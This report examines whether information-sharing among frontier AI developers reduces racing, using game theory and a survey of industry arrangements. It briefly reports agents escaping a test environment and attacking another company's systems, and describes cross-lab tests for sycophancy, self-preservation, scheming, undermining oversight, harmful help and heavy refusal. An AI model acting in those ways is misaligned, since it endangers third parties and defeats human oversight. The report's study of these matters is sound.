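# Whether information-sharing among AI developers reduces racing and mistaken beliefs about rivals' intentions

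## What a race between AI developers is, and what they could tell one another

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. These frontier developers compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investment. Suppose two of them have each finished training a new model, and the safety staff at both want another two months of tests before release. A company loses little by waiting if the other also waits. If the other releases first, the company that waited may lose business and standing to it. Neither knows what the other will do, so each may release early only because it expects the other to. Researchers, executives and lawyers disagree about whether regularly exchanging information would change how the two companies behave, and whether they would behave better.

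### What makes it a race

Economists use the term "technological race" when the largest reward for a new technology goes to the company that develops it first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In this report, a race is a contest in which the gain from being first leads developers to go faster, or take less care, than they would without competitors. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) instead defines an unsafe race by whether developers take risks that society would consider irresponsible. A developer that would skip its tests even without competitors endangers the public, but it is not racing in this report's sense, and news about its rivals will not make it careful.

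Askell and colleagues describe how even companies that care about safety can end up in a "race to the bottom" that makes their systems less safe. One company spends less on safety to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their own safety spending to catch up. They all end up in roughly the same positions as if they had been careful, but with more dangerous systems.

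Competition need not lead companies to neglect safety. Being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can use the leader's research and learn from its customers, and Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Drug companies also hurry to market, but drug testing has not generally collapsed. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and buyers penalize drug companies for unsafe products. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) finds that AI still lacks most of these restraints. A race may also continue indefinitely, with each company trying to stay ahead of the next.

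One harm of racing is that developers take less care with each model. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a British company that tests other companies' models. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, he said that where no hard constraint exists, developers can persuade themselves that they must "cut it a little bit short" to stay in the race.

Racing also leaves less time overall. Even if every developer tested every model thoroughly, new models might arrive so quickly that nobody understood one generation before the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He called for pacing, which means limiting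 the rate of capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The longer test in the opening example would solve the first problem but might not help with this one, because a company can spend two months examining a finished model while it trains the successor.

### Two ways to misjudge a rival

A developer can be wrong about a rival's capabilities or intentions.

One example of the first error concerns computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used to train the company's Claude models. Most of those released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and better algorithms accounted for much of the recent improvement. Developers usually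 keep such figures secret. A competitor that had judged Anthropic's prospects by how much computation it seemed to use could now correct its estimate. It would still not know whether Anthropic would hold back a model if others did the same, and the correction might worry it more, since Anthropic had needed less computation than it assumed.

Intentions are harder to establish, and so are mistakes about them. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's call to slow down as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei gave safety as his reason, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China, which gives the suspicion some basis. Even if the suspicion is mistaken and Chinese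 developers came to believe him, they would not have learned how fast Anthropic was moving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company can sincerely want the industry to slow down while it speeds up itself, and a rival who knew only one of these facts would understand the company poorly.

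Developers sometimes misjudge one another's intentions because they disagree about what is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If one company considers a safety test adequate and another considers it reckless to rely on, each may attribute the other's position to greed rather than to an honest disagreement about the risk.

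### What developers can share, and through whom

Capability information concerns what a developer can do now or will soon be able to do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a history of the company's results on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. The data covered 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a sharp change in early 2026, after which the logarithm of perplexity fell about seven times as fast as in the preceding years. Within two weeks of Pachocki's article, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's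 own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Each company thus learned something about the other's capabilities, but Kaplan notes that the measure covers only the first stage of training and leaves out the later stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

Intention information covers what a developer plans to do and what it would do if rivals slowed down or sped up. The second part is more valuable, because each developer in the opening example needs to know how the other will respond. Amodei's first essay contains both. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever other developers did, but limits on the rate of progress would require the rest of the industry to join.

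Safety information covers vulnerabilities, incidents, threats and protective methods. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI could explain to its competitors how the agents got out without mentioning what it will train next, but a full account of such an escape also reveals something about the abilities of an unreleased model.

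Information about a developer's capabilities mostly corrects mistaken beliefs about those capabilities, but some of it can also help rivals judge the developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, so rivals could use a series of such figures to check whether a developer that had promised restraint was practising it. A developer can also correct false beliefs about its intentions directly by stating them, but only if its rivals believe the statement.

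Safety information does little to correct either error. It can remove the belief that the dangers are small enough to ignore, which Askell and colleagues list among the misconceptions that hinder cooperation. A company that reports its own failures frankly may also earn some trust, but it can still intend to win the race.

What developers can tell one another also depends on the channel. Staff or executives can discuss sensitive matters in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether what they say is true or whether it is proper for competitors to say it. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum has fixed procedures, but its membership leaves out some rivals. A third party can inspect material that a company would never show a competitor and report only the conclusion. Amodei's proposal relies on embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to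 a developer. METR's study of Anthropic shows the compromise this involves. Rivals could read that Anthropic had accelerated, but not exactly how, because the company redacted much of the report. McCandlish explained that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Public disclosure reaches everyone, including foreign developers whom nobody would have invited to a meeting, and the company that publishes cannot control how they use the information.

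### Neither a pact nor a gift

Sharing information leaves each company free to decide what to do next, whereas an agreement to slow down limits that freedom. Holland & Knight warn that American antitrust law may treat such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output. Four subscribers to AI services sued on similar grounds in September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to a company agreeing with its rivals to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself. Pachocki's proposal is close to the boundary between independent decisions and an agreement. By Kaplan's account, developers would individually adopt the same limits, without signing anything with one another, and each would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

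Sharing technology, such as a trained model or the method of training it, changes what a rival can do, whereas sharing information about progress changes only what the rival believes. In 2018 OpenAI went further and promised that if a safety-conscious project with suitable values came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as people) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Protective methods are hard to classify because they are both technology and safety information. Amodei counts on other companies to adopt the ones that Anthropic publishes.

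As Askell and colleagues use the term, companies cooperate when each maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety. They don't need to make an agreement or give each other anything, and they can still compete as hard as they like over everything else.

### Two games and two kinds of signal

The effect of a message depends on what the two developers want. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but prefers to race if the other races. This game is also called the Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. If the developers with the finished models are in this position, each will wait once it is convinced that its rival will run the longer test. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so the same news gives neither a reason to wait,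 even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Askell and colleagues add that a prisoner's dilemma repeated between the same players can come to resemble a Stag Hunt, because each player fears future retaliation and can gain from future cooperation.

It is hard to tell from the developers' own words which game they are in. In July 2026, senior employees of several companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani. People in either game would sign that, since a developer that slows down alone does badly in both.

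Developers also have to decide whether to believe what their rivals say. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* records that when Amodei called for pacing, Elon Musk, whose company was one of those Amodei hoped to slow, replied "Dario is right". Musk may have meant it, but a developer that fully intended to race could have written the same thing.

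A costly signal is an action that a developer with other intentions would have to give up too much to imitate. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A company determined to win above all else would be reluctant to give up six weeks. But competitors would have to know that the delay happened and that caution was the reason, and companies run late for many reasons. Embedded evaluators are a better signal once they have arrived, because a company with something to hide could easily announce them but would risk exposure by giving them access.

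### Four positions

Advocates of reassurance think developers can calm a race through dialogue, by convincing rivals that they will hold back if the rivals do. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) argues that companies are more likely to take precautions when they are confident that their competitors will. Others think that knowing about rivals intensifies a race, since a developer that discovers a competitor close behind has more reason to take risks. A third group prefers deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening a penalty. They want developers to hold back because of what they would lose by racing, whether or not they trust their rivals. The remaining critics think exchange among companies is either too weak to restrain them or, where it does restrain them, a form of collusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions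 whether the industry should police itself at all, and the subscribers' lawsuit alleges that joint restraint is illegal.

These positions differ first on why developers race. If developers race because they misjudge one another's intentions, better information can remove the cause, but if they race for the rewards of winning, they may continue even when they understand one another perfectly. The positions also differ on the effect of sharing information about capabilities, which might reassure a developer that had overestimated its rival and alarm one that had thought itself safely ahead. Other differences concern whether anyone can check a promise of restraint, what would keep a company to that promise once breaking it became profitable, and whether competitors can share enough information to affect their conduct without colluding.

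## What frontier developers exchange in practice

Frontier developers already share a fair amount of information with one another, and nearly all the sharing on record concerns safety. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders wanted a trusted way for companies and governments to share information about AI risks, but the members did not sign an agreement on what they would tell one another until March 2025.

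### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the preceding year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' technical experts and lawyers. It also piloted briefings on material members had already published. When Anthropic described several ways of jailbreaking AI models (getting round their safeguards), the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies, and it did the same with OpenAI's threat reports.

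The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as a working jailbreak or tampered training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorized access to it, and members can share who may be behind an attempt and what traces it leaves. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or operating autonomously.

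The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The first two are plainly safety information, but rivals can also learn how good a model is from a warning about a capability of concern. Still, the only capabilities the agreement covers are dangerous ones. It gives a member no reason to mention that its next model writes better software or will come out in March, and none of the three categories covers a company's plans or how it would respond if a rival slowed down.

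Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information voluntarily and only with one another, and they accept limits on how they use it. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may use it to test its own model, strengthen its defenses or generate training data that repairs a known weakness, but not to make its product more attractive to customers. The Forum does not explain in the brief how it would detect violations of this rule.

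The Forum says it has built what it calls legal and technical architecture that lets members speak candidly while protecting their intellectual property and complying with antitrust law, but it offers little beyond that assurance. Much of the protection probably comes from the narrow scope of the exchanges, since engineers exchanging jailbreaks have no need to discuss prices or release dates.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories during the agreement's first year. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, so it is hard to tell how much anyone disclosed about dangerous capabilities. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions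 about biology or computer security that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

By May the Frontier Model Forum had reported that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe the improvements or say how many exchanges had taken place. Members plausibly found the arrangement useful, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's. But the evidence comes from the organization that runs the arrangement, and it concerns the quality of safeguards, which a company could improve while releasing its next model just as early.

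### Telling rivals and telling the authorities

The May brief mainly aimed to distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, which people often treat as the same thing. Members share information continuously and voluntarily, hoping to prevent problems, and each both gives and receives it. A company reports an incident to a government body when a particular event meets a definition, usually because a law requires it. The Forum distinguishes both from incident response, which means containing the damage while the incident is still going on and is mostly done by the affected company alone.

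A company can therefore report an incident fully without its competitors learning anything, unless the authority passes the news on. Near misses and odd behavior below the legal threshold may go unreported unless companies share them voluntarily. The Forum wants to keep the two systems apart because companies would share less about a near miss if telling other members could trigger a duty to report it. They would also say less if they feared a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. Members thus accept that competition limits how frank they are, even about safety.

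### Sharing against Chinese developers

In April 2026, City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun telling one another about attempts at distillation through the Forum. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model, and a developer can use it to build a similar system much more cheaply. The three companies were mainly concerned about Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which OpenAI had already warned the American government about.

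The Forum had presented its agreement as a way to manage dangers to national security and public safety. Preventing copying could improve safety, since a copied model might lack the original's safeguards. But the companies' commercial reason for preventing it is at least as strong. Chinese models are often cheaper to use, and City AM mentions that Pinterest and Airbnb had experimented with them. It is unclear whether the companies count distillation among the "threats" in the 2025 agreement or have made a separate arrangement.

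Here some competitors exchange information to counter others. DeepSeek learns nothing about the American companies' intentions except that they are working together against it, which could add to Chinese suspicion of American talk about safety. The exchange might ease the pressure to race among the American companies, because a leader that expects to stay ahead of imitators has less reason to hurry. Nobody has shown that either effect occurred.

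### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Most exchange through the Forum is confidential. In the summer of 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on August 27.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In June and early July, Anthropic researchers tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work. It invented difficult situations and acted them out with the model under test, sometimes over 80 turns of conversation. The researchers tested whether the models would flatter users and encourage their delusions, report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, try to preserve themselves, or help people do harm. They also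 tested whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight.

OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, particularly on misuse. When background instructions encouraged cooperation, they often gave simulated users detailed help with plainly harmful requests, including advice on attacking sporting events. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, had some trouble with flattery.

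OpenAI (2025) ran different tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, checking whether they put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, and schemed. The Claude models did well at prioritizing instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In the tests for invented facts, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made fewer false statements but were also less useful. Overall, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

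Anthropic and OpenAI each relaxed some of the filters around their models to make the other's testing easier, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Otherwise they gave each other little beyond what an ordinary software developer could get. Both used the developer API to test models that were already on sale. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, whereas OpenAI was able to publish passages of Claude's reasoning.

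By testing each other's models, OpenAI and Anthropic learned about flaws in their own products and about how a competitor looks for flaws. Seeing how thoroughly a rival tests may also correct a mistaken belief about its intentions, namely that it does not care about safety. But the tests did not cover what either company planned to do next. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, after the tests had ended and before the results appeared, so Anthropic's published findings covered OpenAI's previous generation of models.

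The exercise did not end the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, but they evidently could cooperate on safety tests despite it. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that in the same month Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. OpenAI called the exercise the first major one of its kind and proposed standardizing the testing tools to make future rounds easier. It is unclear whether there has been another round. In 2026 both companies agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who can see material that neither company showed the other in 2025.

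### The talks of 2026 and the planned Standards Authority

In July 2026, a year after that single exercise, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent American organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release and be funded mostly by industry. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on the idea.

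The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies' talks began before Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the talks had lasted several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He also thought the companies could coordinate on safety without an antitrust exemption, which Anthropic had proposed.

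It is much less certain whether they talked about slowing down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the subject as cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development. The Greek news site Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* pointed out at the time that the companies had published no joint statement of the scope or aims of the talks and had not said whether they would exchange test results. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also hinted at private conversations with other AI leaders. If frontier developers tell one another their intentions anywhere, it is probably in conversations like these. They may discuss pace despite the lack of a public record, since a company worried about antitrust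 law would have good reason to keep such a discussion quiet.

Later in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the group's tentative name and reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but changed their plan because a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. There was no sign of a launch by early December 2026.

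Such a body could affect racing more than the Forum's agreement does. If two companies with finished models had to meet the same testing standard, each would know something about the other's plans. How much it knew would depend on enforcement, which the companies have not settled. A testing standard also would not limit the pace of training.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed a short document with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They agreed to set up four layers of control: safeguards that monitor a model during training and use, an internal team that checks the safeguards,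 an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord's important clause for exchange among rivals is a promise to "meet regularly to establish standards", quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm adds that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The accord includes Musk's company, which does not belong to the Forum, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that the others depend on. It does not include Forum members Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer belongs to either group.

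The dates the companies have accepted since then concern their own internal arrangements. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which covers a December 3 meeting with government officials, reports that each company was to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls were to follow by January 31, 2027, and the companies would aim to have their board committees meet by that date. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports the same program. None of these steps limits how fast a company develops its models or requires it to share its plans with the others. They might eventually make a company's promises more credible to its rivals, but only if the rivals can see what the auditors find.

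*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start". On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented a large set of new products, including a more independent personal assistant. The launch suggests that OpenAI saw no conflict between signing the accord and competing as hard as before. It does not prove that the accord failed to restrain anyone, because OpenAI must have prepared the products long before.

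In November, a wider group of six countries and ten companies signed a similar pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to give early warnings and to disclose their frontier models' capabilities, limitations and risks, which covers more capability information than the accord does. The Canadian company Cohere signed, though its chief executive had accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" two months earlier. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the pledge.

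### What the arrangements leave out

According to the available accounts, none of the written arrangements commits a developer to tell its rivals how fast it plans to go or what it would do if they slowed down. Even a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to loosen antitrust law for information-sharing among developers covers only loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, NDTV Profit reports. The clearest information about pace has come from outside these channels, in measurements of training progress that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

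There is also no evidence that any of the arrangements has slowed a race or made one worse. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic happened while the Forum's agreement was in force, but Anthropic might have gone even faster without it. To find out whether sharing information changes what companies do, researchers would need to know what each company believed about its rivals beforehand, what it learned, and whether it then changed a release date or testing schedule. The companies have not published such records.

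| Arrangement | Members | Kind of information | Are intentions or pace covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | No |
| Cross-testing, summer 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Results of safety tests on released models | No |
| Sharing on distillation, reported April 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Attempts by others to copy their models | No |
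| Three-company talks, 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Safety cooperation, with details private | Unknown |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI as founders | Testing standards, incident reports, certification of auditors | Not in the reported plan |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Safety standards and best practices, at regular meetings | No |
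| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, and six countries | Early warnings; capabilities, limitations and risks of models | No commitment reported |
| Published training measurements, late 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, open to all readers | Progress in the first stage of training | Past pace, but no binding plans |

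## The case that dialogue calms a race

The written arrangements do not cover what each developer would do if the others slowed down, which people who believe in reassurance consider the information most likely to calm a race. They argue that some developers would hold back if they were sure their rivals would too, but that at present they are unsure. Regular dialogue can make them surer, and so it will lead some of them to take more care.

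Even a company that cares only about profit may prefer a careful race to a careless one because, as OpenAI pointed out in 2019, a failure at one company can damage public trust in the whole industry. But dialogue will do little or nothing to calm a race if developers would race whatever their rivals did, already understand one another, or cannot believe one another.

### How sure a developer has to be

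Take the two companies with finished models again. Each can run the longer safety test, which counts here as caution, or release early, which counts as racing. Suppose that a developer values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is cautious** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. A developer does better to be cautious if its rival is cautious (4 against 3) and to race if its rival races (2 against 0). Its choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival being cautious. Caution earns 4*p* on average, and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so caution is better only if *p* is above 2/3.

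A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be cautious will race, since racing earns 2.6 on average and caution 2.4. If a conversation raises that estimate to 70%, caution earns 2.8 and racing 2.7, so the developer will run the longer test even though its goals haven't changed. But if a conversation raised the estimate from 20% to 50%, the developer would still race, despite the much larger change in its beliefs.

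If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release will win most of the customers, racing earns 3*p* + 2. Caution is then better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a developer that was certain of its rival's caution would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and if the companies play it only once, trust will not help.

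Askell and colleagues make the same comparison with variables in place of numbers. They conclude that five things favor caution: more trust in the rival, a larger benefit from mutual caution, a smaller loss from being cautious alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse result when everyone races. In the original example, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favors caution lowers the necessary confidence from 2/3 to 1/2. Dialogue can change how a company sees the payoffs as well as how much it trusts its rival. If one company persuades another that a careless race would end badly for both, the second company needs less confidence in the first before it will wait.

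### An idea from the study of war

Political scientists developed this reasoning to explain why states that want peace still arm against one another. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Those states arm in response, and every state ends up worse off. Jervis used the Stag Hunt to show that this can happen even when every state's first choice is for nobody to arm. A hunter may leave his post because he thinks another hunter cannot resist a rabbit, or because he thinks the other hunter distrusts a third. Voicing these doubts makes matters worse, because it gives the others more reason to expect him to leave.

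A state that wants to reassure a rival therefore has to do more than announce peaceful plans. Jervis thought it should also convince the rival that it expects cooperation in return and will not exploit the rival's restraint. Inspections help. Dividing one large exchange into many small ones also helps, because each side then risks little at any step and can see how the other behaves before taking the next.

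Jervis considered the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. Similarly, a developer with ample money and loyal customers should be able to finish its tests even if a rival might release first, but one that would lose its investors if it came second may have to act on a rumor.

He also warned that leaders often assume others can see their good intentions, so when a rival reacts with alarm, they conclude that the rival must be aggressive. A developer that thinks its concern for safety is obvious could make this mistake about a competitor that had sped up only to keep pace with it. But leaders can also reassure a rival that really is aggressive. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they believed that misunderstanding had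 helped cause the First World War.

More trust can reduce restraint, even among players who badly want to avoid disaster. In the game Jervis calls Chicken, each side most wants to exploit the other, but mutual racing is the worst outcome for both. If racing alone earns 5, mutual caution 4, caution alone 0 and mutual racing −10, a developer will be cautious only while it thinks its rival is less than about 91% likely to be cautious. Once it is more confident than that, it will race because it thinks mutual racing is unlikely. Developers who think an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe may be in this game, and if so, fully reassuring each other would be a mistake.

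Jervis blamed the spiral of arming partly on leaders' failure to understand it. In 1997 Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, showed how to analyze the spiral with rational states that do not know one another's aims. Some are greedy and others want only security, and each can learn something about the other from how it arms. In Kydd's later work on trust, a state cooperates once its confidence in the other exceeds a minimum determined by its own payoffs, such as the 2/3 in the example.

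### When a promise can be worth something

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a serious objection to this in 1990. In the first example, a developer that has already decided to race earns 3 if its rival is cautious and only 2 if the rival races. It wants its rival to be cautious, so it will promise to be cautious itself. An honest developer will make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it.

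Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found conditions under which cheap talk works despite this problem. They wrote about two countries deciding whether to build weapons, but their reasoning fits other contests with the same structure. In AI terms, each developer would suffer some loss from racing, known only to itself, which might reflect how much it minds the added danger. If both are cautious, both score 0. A developer that races takes its loss, and gets a small bonus if its rival is cautious. A developer that is cautious while its rival races suffers a bigger loss than any developer would from racing. For a few developers, the loss from racing is smaller than the bonus, and these committed racers will race whatever they expect their rival to do. All the others would prefer mutual caution.

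Without communication, a few committed racers can be enough to make everyone race. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the loss from being cautious alone is 12, and the bonus is 0.5. Only 5% of developers are committed racers, but a developer with a cost of 1 would rather race than accept a 5% chance of losing 12. Once developers like that race too, the share of racers rises to about 11%, and the greater risk leads others with higher costs to race. The share then rises to 17%, 25%, 34% and eventually 100%. Each developer may know that its rival is very probably not a committed racer and still race, because it knows the rival is making the same calculation.

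Baliga and Sjöström give a condition under which universal racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which nobody would gain by changing their own choice. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of developers whose cost of racing is at most *c*, and let *d* be the loss from being cautious alone. The condition is that *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*. In the example, *F*(*c*) × *d* is 1.2*c*, so the condition holds.

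Now suppose each developer first announces that it is a "dove" or a "hawk", without being bound by what it says. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the most careful and the most aggressive developers say the same thing, and those in between say the other. If instead the careful developers said "dove" and the aggressive ones said "hawk", the aggressive ones would do better to lie, and the scheme would fail.

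| Developer | Announces | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest cost of racing) | Dove | Races |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | Holds back if its rival also said hawk, otherwise races |
| Normal (higher cost of racing) | Dove | Holds back if its rival also said dove, otherwise races |

Very tough developers say "dove" because they want to race against a cautious rival. Normal developers say it because saying "hawk" would more often lead to a race. Fairly tough developers care most about matching their rival, and after saying "hawk" they know exactly what the rival will do. A normal developer that hears "dove" still cannot tell whether its rival is normal or very tough, but it can rule out fairly tough. Fear had spread through that middle group, so ruling it out stops the fear from spreading.

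Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the numbers above shows that, with talk, the chance that both developers hold back could rise from zero to about 43%. In about 27% of pairings a very tough developer takes advantage of a normal one, and in the remaining 30% both race. If the bonus for racing alone is 0.05 instead of 0.5, both hold back about 71% of the time. Baliga and Sjöström prove that making the bonus, and with it the share of committed racers, small enough can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero.

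Their result depends on that bonus being small. If striking first brings a large advantage, they write, the contest is probably a prisoner's dilemma, where talking beforehand is useless. The careful side also has to accept some betrayals, because committed racers will never identify themselves. Talk makes a calmer outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, since there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and races.

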